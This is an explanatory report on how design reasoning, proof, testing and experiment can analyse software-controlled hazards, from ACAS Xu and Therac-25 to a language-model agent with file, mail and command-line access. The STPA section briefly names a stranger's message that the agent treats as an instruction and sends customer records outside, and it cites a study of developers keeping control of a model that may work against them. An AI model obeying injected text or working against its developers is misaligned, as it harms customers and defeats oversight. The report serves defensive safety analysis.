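# How far design reasoning, proof, testing and experiment can analyse software-controlled hazards in AI systems

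## What does it mean to analyse a hazard that software controls?

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out, before a system enters service, how it could do harm and what would prevent that harm. A growing share of this work concerns software, because programs now steer aircraft, regulate chemical plants and set the doses that medical pumps deliver. People wrote some of these programs line by line. Others contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and the newest kind takes instructions in ordinary language and acts on other computer systems. Analysis of any of them starts from the same few terms, several of which have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

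### Hazards, failures and faults

A program is an abstraction, so it cannot burn or explode, as a column on software safety in Communications of the ACM points out. Physical harm usually takes physical energy, so software does damage through the things it controls. In the column's example, a flight controller registers a stall when there is none and issues a command that would rescue a stalled aircraft but endangers this aircraft. The same program connected to a simulator would hurt nobody. Software can also control things people value that have no moving parts, for example when it can transfer money or publish a patient's file.

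In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) distinguish a loss from a hazard. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked aircraft or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with some conditions in its surroundings, leads to a loss. In their example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and on how near the closest town is. The plant's engineers cannot be sure of controlling either, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that nobody ever wants the system to enter. "Aircraft closer together than the minimum separation" therefore qualifies, but "aircraft in flight" does not, because aircraft are meant to fly, even though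 they might crash. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint, which is that aircraft must keep the minimum separation.

Some hazards begin with something breaking, but not all do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard terms for breakage. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Corrosion and radiation cause physical faults. A design fault is a mistake present in the system from the start, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Program text does not corrode, so software testers look for design faults.

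Yet a system can enter a hazardous state while every part of it works. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its final descent. The software had to shut the engines off as soon as sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors were also expected to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. Its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, and a false signal triggered the shutdown while the lander was still 40 metres above the ground. An analyst who checked how each part might fail would have found nothing wrong.

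### The right system and the right specification

The lander lacked an adequate specification, meaning an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is right for what people actually need. The lander's software could have passed verification and still destroyed the spacecraft, because the mistake was in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues call such a mistake a specification fault, and observe that people may recognise one only after it has caused damage.

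Usage of "verification" and "validation" varies, which causes confusion. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* compares the definitions in two international standards and finds that IEC 61508, which governs safety-related electronic systems, describes software validation as confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification. Under that definition, both words refer to conformity with the specification, and engineers have no term for software that meets the specification but acts wrongly in circumstances the specification does not cover. The chapter also cites Michael Jackson, a writer on software requirements, who observes that specialists in different parts of a system often contribute requirements that contradict each other. These contradictions often go unnoticed, and no system can satisfy a specification that contains them.

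A specification can also be right for one system and wrong for another. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable, but engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the rocket was lost. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) uses the case to show that dependability is not an intrinsic property of software, and that a claim about a system means little unless it states the property and the conditions assumed. The report also judges that systems fail far more often because they meet circumstances for which the specified behaviour is missing or inappropriate than because of simple coding errors. If that is right, even a perfect proof that a program meets its specification does not address the larger source of failures.

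### A learned component: ACAS Xu

A learned component is a part whose behaviour developers set by training it on data instead of programming it directly. Nearly all the learned components relevant to this report are neural networks.

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its nodes, often called neurons, are arranged in an input layer, hidden layers and an output layer. Each hidden node multiplies the values in the preceding layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) deals with a very common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If V is the column of values in one layer, W the table of weights and B the column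 of biases, the next hidden layer holds ReLU(WV + B). During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a finite set of examples, and the developers expect the network to behave sensibly on inputs outside that set. Even in a tiny network, the weights show only indirectly what the network does. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden nodes that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is the first minus the second. For x = 3 the nodes hold 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they hold 0 and 3, so the output always equals the input. A person can check this by hand for two nodes, but not for several hundred.

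ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft of a collision-avoidance system called Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. Its designers worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers replaced the table in an early prototype with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes, and those networks became a standard test case for people who try to prove things about neural networks. Each network takes five inputs:

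- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder;
- the direction in which the intruder lies;
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own;
- the speed of the aircraft itself;
- the speed of the intruder.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, 300 in all, which turn these numbers into five scores, one for each possible piece of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It selects which network to run from the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the design rounds to one of nine values. There is one network for each combination, which makes 45.

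Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, define the hazard as a horizontal distance of under 500 feet between two aircraft when the time to loss of vertical separation is zero. A computer can check this instantly from the positions and speeds of the aircraft.

The hazard concerns two aircraft over a stretch of time, but a network takes input from a single moment. An analyst can specify a property of one network at one moment, for instance that it never gives "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers call this an open-loop property. A network can satisfy every listed open-loop property and the flight can still end in a collision, because an aircraft that has begun to turn needs time to come round, and the system may change its advice a second later. Safety of the flight is a closed-loop property, so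 to establish it an analyst has to model the network and the motion of both aircraft together.

### An agent built on a language model

A large language model is a neural network, much larger than those of ACAS Xu, that developers train on text to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent consists of such a model and a program that runs it. The program gives the model a task in words and a list of tools, such as reading and writing files, running commands or sending mail. It carries out any tool request in the model's output, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the task ends. Suppose a company gives such an agent access to its files, its mail and a command line. The agent's computation affects the world through these tools, as ACAS Xu's does through turns.

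Some hazards of this agent are easy to write down. A program could check whether "a customer record is on a server outside the company" or "a file outside the project folder has been deleted". But neither state is always bad, because the user may have asked for the deletion, and the record may have gone to the company's own auditor. The company wants to rule out something closer to "the agent does something unsafe or unintended". Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against using those words, because a hazard that contains them is circular, in that it uses the idea it is supposed to define.

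*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, describes the same divide. For robots and control systems, researchers can often define safety as staying within a set of permitted states. For example, a small drone must not hit the ceiling. For people who use chatbots or clinicians who receive treatment recommendations, safety matters just as much but is less well defined, because the same action can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another. The setting can matter for robots too, since a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

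The inputs also differ. An ACAS Xu network receives only five numbers, each within a known range, whereas the agent can receive any text, including text that strangers have put into a web page or a message. Most of the work on ACAS Xu is verification, but much of the work on the agent is validation, done before there is anything exact to verify.

### Can it happen, and how often?

Once a hazard is stated exactly, two questions remain, which people regularly confuse. The first is whether any sequence of events, however unlikely, can take the system from a permitted starting point into the hazard. The second is how often that happens in use. Avižienis and colleagues make a related distinction between qualitative evaluation, which identifies the combinations of events that would lead to failure, and quantitative evaluation, which uses probabilities.

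ACAS Xu shows that whether a collision can happen and how often it happens can have very different answers. Bak and Tran searched for collision courses, assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even under these generous assumptions, the search usually found one in less than a minute, so the system can fly an aircraft into a collision. They also simulated random encounters in 100 batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters. That is about seven collisions in all 100 batches, so at least 93 batches contained none, and someone who had run only one batch would very probably have seen no collisions.

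A hazard's measured frequency also depends on how the encounters are sampled. Bak and Tran sampled theirs evenly across the permitted speeds and angles. An earlier simulation of the networks, which drew encounters from the statistics of actual manoeuvres and added sensor noise, gave a near-collision probability of about one in 10,000. Engineers call the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in real use its operational profile, and a hazard frequency is meaningless without one.

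A common measure for collision-avoidance systems compares the number of near collisions in simulation with and without the system. A system can do well on this aggregate measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. In one of Bak and Tran's cases, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system's advice turned it back.

Asking whether a hazard can occur at all often gets a trivial yes. A pilot who is faster than the other aircraft and means to hit it can do so whatever any advisory system recommends. Analysts therefore ask whether the hazard can occur under stated assumptions about the surroundings, and a "no" is only as reliable as those assumptions. Whether this question matters more than how often the hazard occurs depends on the source of the inputs. Weather produces the one encounter in 21 million only by chance, but an attacker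 who can send text to an agent may try thousands of messages to find one that works, so a low average rate gives little assurance against attack.

### Four methods and the answers they give

In design-level reasoning, an analyst examines how a system is put together without running it. The analyst traces which commands the software can issue and what could prevent each one from causing the hazard. This produces a list of ways the hazard could occur, or an argument that it cannot occur in a particular way, whatever the software computes. For example, an agent cannot make payments if it has no password for the payment system and no way to get one.

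Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that a model of the system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. A run can end with a proof, with a counterexample (an input for which the model violates the specification), or with no result because the computer ran out of time. Since a proof covers only the model, someone still has to show that the model resembles the real system.

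In systematic testing, engineers choose inputs by some rule, run the system on them, and compare each output with what it should have been. Whatever decides whether an output is right is called the test oracle. For the ACAS Xu networks, the original lookup table can serve as the oracle, while for the agent it may have to be a person who reads through what the agent did. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence. Even if a system passes every test, it may still fail on an input that nobody tried.

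Repeated experiment means running the system many times under controlled conditions and counting how often something happens. It is particularly suited to language models because developers usually set them to pick each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different actions on different runs. The result is an estimated rate with a margin of error. *Science of Safe AI* notes that statistical methods fit the uncertainty of learned models more naturally than proof does, but can give only probabilistic guarantees. The rate also applies only to the conditions of the experiment, so a team that runs its agent a thousand times on one task needs a separate argument to apply the rate to another.

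## Is software harder to analyse than a physical system?

Structural engineers also have to extrapolate from conditions they tested to conditions they did not. A bridge designer never tests every combination of lorries and wind, yet few people think the bridge unsafe for that reason. Many computer scientists have argued that software permits much less extrapolation, however skilled the programmers are. Their argument starts from the premise that most physical systems respond smoothly to change and that most fail because a part has worn out.

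### Smooth responses and sudden ones

Suppose a steel beam sags 2 millimetres under a load of 10 tonnes and 4 millimetres under 20. An engineer can interpolate between these measurements to infer that it will sag about 3 millimetres under 15 tonnes, without testing that load. If the heaviest expected load is 20 tonnes, the engineer can design the beam to carry 60, a safety factor of three. This margin allows for weak steel, an overloaded lorry and calculation mistakes, including ones nobody has noticed.

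In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that software is harder to analyse than the products of traditional engineering. He wrote it on resigning from a panel that advised the US government on computing for a planned defence against nuclear missiles. Continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, he argued, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. Systems built from switches can jump between states, but before computers they had few enough states for engineers to test them all. For a mixed system, such as a circuit with a few diodes, engineers list the discrete states and apply continuous mathematics within each. Computer hardware has many more states, but it consists largely of small repeated circuits, and engineers can test one such circuit exhaustively. Software has too many states to test exhaustively and too little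 repetition to make the same approach work.

A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would need 585 years to try them all. Passing a test on one input is also weak evidence that the program works on the next. If a program stores whole numbers in 16 bits, the largest value it can hold is usually 32,767, and adding 1 to that typically gives −32,768. A tester who tried adding 1 to 32,765 and 32,766 would have seen nothing wrong.

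Control Design's trade-press article *Reliability in Control Software* describes a control console that stopped responding on one of a new operator's first shifts. The manufacturer had more than 400 units in the field, and their combined 8 million operating hours had not revealed the fault. Extensive testing did not reproduce it either. Then a test engineer visited the site and noticed that the operator typed very fast. If someone pressed the alarm-acknowledge key within 32 milliseconds of the alarm-silence key, a routine overwrote a critical area of memory.

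Software has no general counterpart to safety factors. A programmer can leave spare memory or processor time, but neither will correct a wrong comparison in the code. The National Research Council points out that statistical methods from manufacturing do not transfer well to software. A manufacturer that makes thousands of identical bolts can test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, but software engineers rarely produce the same thing twice.

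Parnas thought this difference was fundamental and expected no technology to remove it. Mathematical logic can deal with discontinuous functions, but he judged that the programmers and computers of the time could not handle the expressions it needs for a real program. *Computing for SDI* (1985), an unpublished note in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, objects that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. The two positions are partly compatible. Programs will remain discontinuous, but how well people can reason about them depends on their tools, which have changed since 1985. In *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990) still counted methods for testing software's reliability among the most controversial issues of the age.

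### Wear and design faults

Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, calls software pure design because it does not wear out, and attributes all its unreliability to human intellectual failures. The standard defence against wear is to install spares. If each of two pumps has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and either can do the job alone, the chance of both failing that day is one in a million, provided that they fail independently. But two copies of a program fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second adds no protection against a design fault.

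The independence of failures is an assumption for pumps as well as for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider it reasonable for hardware when the spares have separate housings and power supplies, are electrically isolated and have enough shielding, though they concede that nobody can prove or test it. Engineers accept it for physical reasons, and Butler and Finelli see no equally good reasons to assume it for programming errors, which come from human reasoning.

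Some engineers reject failure rates for software altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022) say in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that many practising engineers distrust the claim that software fails randomly and that the statistics of hardware failure therefore apply. Butler and Finelli agree that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But a program's inputs arrive more or less at random, so one whose fault never changes still fails at random times, and it makes sense to measure how often it fails.

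In 1978 researchers proposed N-version programming, which gives software spares that differ from one another. Several teams separately write a program from one specification, the computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority answer. If there are only two versions and they disagree, neither has a majority, but the disagreement still shows that something is wrong. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by more than a set amount, since the crew could fly and land without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its versions disagreed. Comparing versions doesn't reveal a mistake they all make, so independence matters here too.

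### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a small anti-missile program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to qualify. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

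Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance does not explain it. Some pairs failed together much more often than the average. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written in California, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

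The students had independently made similar mistakes. The program has to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which it can do from the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of those same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's limited precision. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Another possible explanation is that compilers and tests catch random slips but miss shared misconceptions.

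Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer. A single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have made failures several hundred times rarer.

These results started a long dispute, in which Knight and Leveson say nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, the lead author of the taxonomy of faults and failures, and his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their complaints that students had written the programs as classwork, that the task was small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. They had deliberately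 kept the specification to six pages, because a longer one tells programmers how to solve the problem and makes the versions more alike. One participant with over ten years of professional experience had written a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none.

Their best evidence is a later experiment in which a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA ran 20 versions written at four universities, using a method close to the critics' own, and also found that failures were not independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the group's report, starts from the same contrast between physical wear, where independence is generally accepted, and design faults, where it is not. But these experiments all used students and small programs, so they do not show how large the effect would be among professionals. Knight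 and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied and never claimed that N-version programming does not work.

### Why no experiment can establish independence

Even an experiment that found independent failures would not have settled the question for aircraft. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that each fail once in a million runs. The system fails when any two versions fail together and outvote the third. There are three such pairs, so if failures are independent, the system fails in about 3 × (10^−6)^2 of runs. At one run per second, that is about 10^−8 failures per hour, which is within the range of ultra-high reliability. Without independence, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10^−2 per hour.

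Finding out whether the versions fail independently would require observing them fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail together once in 10 million hours, far more often than independence predicts. A team could test for 100 years and would most likely see no joint failure, so it might wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. Experiments can therefore refute independence where failures are fairly common, but they cannot confirm it where failures are extremely rare, which is where aircraft need the assumption.

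Language models have made extra versions cheap to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, reports that people have begun using them to write many versions of a program from one specification, which used to cost about N times as much as writing one. The lower cost does not make the versions fail independently. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, including the same textbook errors, so there is reason to expect shared misconceptions like the forgotten 180 degrees.

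The same doubt applies when one model checks another's work. If two models each get 5% of tasks wrong and their errors are independent, both will fail on one task in 400. If half of each model's errors are shared, both will fail on one task in 40. When both fail, a voter can at least raise an alarm if their wrong answers differ. A developer who relies on such checks therefore has to measure joint errors on the tasks in question, as Knight and Leveson did, rather than multiply the models' separate error rates.

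### What makes software easier to study

In other respects software is much easier to study than a bridge. An engineer can restart a crashed program from the same state, run it again on the same input and record every intermediate value. A beam loaded until it breaks can't be tested again, and the next one contains slightly different steel. Knight and Leveson spread their million inputs over fifteen computers. They then found and corrected 45 faults, and made it possible to switch each correction on or off to see which failures each fault caused. Engineers can't repeat a bridge collapse with one crack removed. Bak and Tran's simulations of ACAS Xu covered 150 million encounters without risking an aircraft.

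Exact copying also has an advantage, because one correction repairs a fault that defeats every copy at once, whereas the owner of 1,000 worn pumps has to inspect each one. No record exists of every flaw in a steel beam, while a program's owner can read every instruction in it, but may still not understand how it will behave. Parnas observed that even well-structured programs surprise people, because the human mind cannot take in all the conditions that arise when the parts interact.

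Replay also has limits. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* notes that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. The deliberate randomness in language models makes failures even harder to reproduce.

Not all physical systems are as well behaved as the beam. A slender column carries a growing load with little visible change until it suddenly buckles. Some systems are chaotic, so small differences in their starting state grow rapidly. If an error in the starting angle of a double pendulum doubles every half second, it grows about a thousandfold in five seconds, and interpolating between two test swings soon becomes useless.

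Hardware has design faults too. The National Research Council reports that engineers designing a car used simulation tools to examine its electronics and found that the air bags would deploy if the radio was on and the driver braked while a rear window was moving. They caught the fault before any cars had to be recalled. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Littlewood argues that because engineers now control wear so well, design faults cause more of hardware's unreliability than they used to, and that everything he says about software applies to design faults in general. The only possible exception he makes is for systems simple enough that someone can argue they are completely correct.

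Understanding a physical mechanism does not guarantee a safe decision. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold, and Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unsafe at any AUC* that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of the risk. They conclude that AI systems are less novel and easier to assess than people suppose, because the organisational causes of disasters are familiar. This is a good reason not to exempt AI from ordinary safety engineering, but it does not help an engineer predict what a particular network will do on an untested input.

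Software and hardware therefore differ less than Parnas's contrast suggests when both are complex and new. Much of bridges' advantage comes from designers reusing what has worked, a habit Littlewood finds much rarer in software.

### Learned components are continuous but can be steep

The ACAS Xu networks appear at first to belong among the mixed systems that Parnas considered manageable. The 45 networks amount to a small number of discrete states, and within each one the five scores are continuous functions of five numbers. The advice changes abruptly when two scores tie for lowest, but an analyst can find the ties by studying the scores.

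Continuity promises less than Parnas's account implies, however. It guarantees that a small enough change in the input produces a small change in the output, without fixing how small is enough. For interpolation an engineer needs a limit on steepness, meaning a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Three ReLU nodes are enough to make a function for which L is large:

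f(x) = ReLU(1000(x − 0.549)) − 2 ReLU(1000(x − 0.550)) + ReLU(1000(x − 0.551))

An engineer who tests this function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets zero all eleven times, but at x = 0.55 the output is 1. The function is continuous, but it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back within a stretch 0.002 wide, so its maximum slope, L, is 1,000. An engineer who knew L would need tests 0.0002 apart, or about 5,000 of them, to predict every output to within 0.1. For a function of five inputs, a grid that fine has about 3 × 10^18 points.

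Networks trained in the ordinary way are steep in some directions, which makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. In a small enough region, a ReLU network usually just multiplies each input value by a fixed number and adds up the results. A modest photograph contains about 150,000 colour values. If an attacker shifts each one by 1% in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the 150,000 tiny effects add together. If the shifts have random directions instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is nearly 400 times smaller. A network can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail when an attacker calculates the change.

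Verifiers can sometimes compute a limit on a network's steepness, but they cannot practically list its discrete states as Parnas's engineers did with diodes. Each ReLU node either passes its sum on or returns zero, so the 300 nodes of one ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 combinations, about 10^90, each with its own formula. Many of these combinations can never occur, but finding out which ones takes a large computation. Learned components are therefore continuous, like a beam, but have something like as many states as a program. Like other software, they also don't wear out and can be copied exactly, so a message that misleads one company's agent is likely to mislead every other agent that runs the same model with similar instructions and tools.

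The calculation inside a language model is continuous, but this is of limited use for analysis because the model's input changes by whole words or pieces of words. There is no sentence halfway between "delete the old invoices" and "do not delete the old invoices". The output is also discrete, since the agent's program either runs a command or does not. An agent that archives the March invoices correctly will probably do the same for May, and its owner may have good practical reasons to expect so. But the owner cannot calculate how strongly the first success supports that expectation, because there is no measure of distance between the two requests and no known limit on how sharply the agent's behaviour can change between them.

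## How much can be settled by reasoning about the design?

An agent without a password for the payment system cannot make a payment, no matter what its language model computes. Engineers have several methods for finding arguments like this one, which rely only on the design, and for finding the parts of a system where no such argument exists.

### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the hazard at the top of a page and asks what could immediately cause it. An OR gate joins the causes to the hazard if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them if all are needed together. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, until the branches end in events simple enough to have a known failure rate, such as a valve sticking. A minimal cut set is a set of these events that together produce the hazard, with every event in the set needed. If a minimal cut set contains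 only one event, the design has a single point of failure, which the analyst can see in the tree before estimating any probabilities.

Some radiotherapy machines can fire a weak electron beam at the patient, or a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target that turns it into X-rays. The hazard is the strong beam firing with the target out of the way. Suppose the controls of one such machine set up this combination once in 10,000 treatments, and its interlock (a device that physically blocks an action unless some condition holds) fails to block the beam once in 1,000 attempts. The hazard needs both events. If they are independent, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities, which gives one overdose in 10 million treatments. Without the interlock, the figure would be one in 10,000.

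This calculation requires a probability for every event at the bottom of the tree, and there is rarely a defensible one for software faults. Kroll and colleagues describe a common abuse in which an organisation accepts a manufacturer's assertion that a part rarely fails, multiplies several such figures together and dismisses the result as negligible. A tree that lists only broken parts also has no branch for an accident in which nothing broke, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

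### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a real machine of this kind, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold to hospitals in Canada and the United States. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

A turntable moved either the X-ray target or the equipment for electron treatment into the beam's path. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam if the turntable was in the wrong place. The designers of the Therac-25 left out much of this hardware and relied on software for the checks, some of it reused from older machines.

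In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription was for electrons, then corrected it to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any correction completed within that time. One part of the program had already used the original entry to set the strength of the beam, while another used the corrected entry to position the turntable. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. The same thing happened at the same hospital three weeks later. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault only after this second accident, by practising until she could type the correction fast enough.

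An accident in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program added 1 to a counter on each pass through a set-up routine, and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, so it returned to zero after 255, and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button on one of those passes.

The Therac-20 also contained the fault that operators triggered by typing quickly, but it had hurt nobody because its hardware shut off the beam and blew a fuse. Its years of safe use were therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, but the designers of the Therac-25 kept only the software. They left programming errors out of their fault tree on the grounds that testing had reduced them, yet they put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^−11, without justifying the number.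 After an earlier overdose, the manufacturer could not reproduce the problem, blamed a switch, replaced it and announced that the machine was safer by at least five orders of magnitude. According to Kroll and colleagues, people kept discounting the reports because they were overconfident in the design. The eventual repairs put protection back into hardware, including a circuit that could cut off the beam after one faulty pulse.

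Interlocks can be wrong too. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. To prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, an interlock in its software disabled reverse thrust unless it received pulses from turning wheels. The aircraft aquaplaned on the wet runway, so its wheels did not turn, and it ran off the end even though the interlock worked as specified. The article notes that its account is simplified, and suggests that somebody might have noticed the bad assumption if the requirement had mentioned being on the ground instead of wheel pulses.

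### STPA, worked on an agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as control problems and looks for commands that are unsafe in the circumstances in which they are given, even if nothing has broken. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas sets out four steps, which an analyst could apply to the company agent that can use files, mail and a command line.

The analyst begins with the losses and hazards. Here the loss is that customers' private data reach people with no right to them, and the hazard is that a customer record is on an outside server without the approval of the person responsible for it. The definition includes the lack of approval because a hazard should be something that nobody ever wants, and people sometimes want a record to be on an outside server.

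The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and components give commands to which others, and what information comes back. The user gives the agent a task. The language model produces a tool request, the program around it passes the request to the mail system, and the mail system returns a line of text such as "sent". The diagram already shows a weakness, because the returned text does not include who received the message.

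In the third step, the analyst takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts, which for the command "send this file" give results like these:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the agent |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something gives it when it causes a hazard | The agent sends customer records to an outside address that nobody approved |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent does not send the security team a warning about a leak it has found |
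| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent sends the file before the step that removes customers' names |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps forwarding daily reports after the auditor's contract has ended |

Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command. A stranger's message may contain text that the model treats as an instruction. The approved address may be a mailing list that an outsider has since joined. The user may have approved an earlier version of the file, which contained no customer data. No part fails in any of these cases. The remedies are also design changes. The mail system could expand mailing lists before sending, and an approval could apply only to one exact file and recipient.

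In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published scenario in which developers try to keep control of a model that may be working against them. He reports finding causes that less structured analysis may miss. These extra causes are useful to know, but STPA does not give their probabilities and cannot prove that the list is complete.

Completeness is especially hard to achieve for an agent with a command line. A chemical plant has a fixed number of valves, so an analyst can go through the commands one by one. A command line gives the agent too many ways to move a file for anyone to list, and an analysis of "send mail" covers only one of them. The practical answer is to reduce what there is to analyse. If the machine running the agent has no network connection except through the mail system, the analyst again has a short list of commands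 to study. Kroll and colleagues think that designing a hazard out in this way is better than adding controls, and that AI research neglects it.

### Letting an untrusted controller act under supervision

Often the designer can't take the dangerous command away, because the system needs it. A drone has to be able to climb, although climbing is how it would hit the ceiling. Runtime assurance lets an unverified component act only while a simpler, verified monitor finds the system safe. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace the pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It has four parts:

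- an untrusted controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, such as a neural network;
- a verified fallback controller, which may do nothing more ambitious than stop;
- a monitor, which measures the state of the system;
- a switching rule, which hands control to the fallback when the system comes too close to danger.

The switching rule must act while the fallback can still recover. Suppose the ceiling is 4 metres up and the fallback can slow a climb by 4 metres per second every second. From height h and climbing speed v, the drone comes to rest at height h + v²/8. The fallback can therefore recover from any state in which

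h + v²/8 ≤ 4.

The monitor checks ten times a second. Between checks, the untrusted controller might accelerate the drone upwards as hard as the motors allow. Suppose this is also 4 metres per second every second. A drone climbing at 2 metres per second could then rise 0.22 metres and reach 2.4 metres per second by the next check, and it would need another 0.72 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback once the drone is less than 0.94 metres from the ceiling, or above 3.06 metres. If it waited until 3.9 metres, the drone would hit the ceiling even if the fallback took over correctly, because stopping from 2 metres per second takes half a metre.

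The proof goes from one check to the next. Suppose the fallback can recover at the present check. If it could still recover after the worst that the untrusted controller can do before the next check, the monitor lets that controller continue. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once, while it can still recover. A drone that starts in a recoverable state therefore never reaches the ceiling. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller picks its commands, so the controller could be a network with a billion weights or even a random number generator, though the latter would trigger the fallback too often for the drone to be useful. The analyst only has to verify the fallback and the monitor, which compares a few numbers and is small enough to prove correct.

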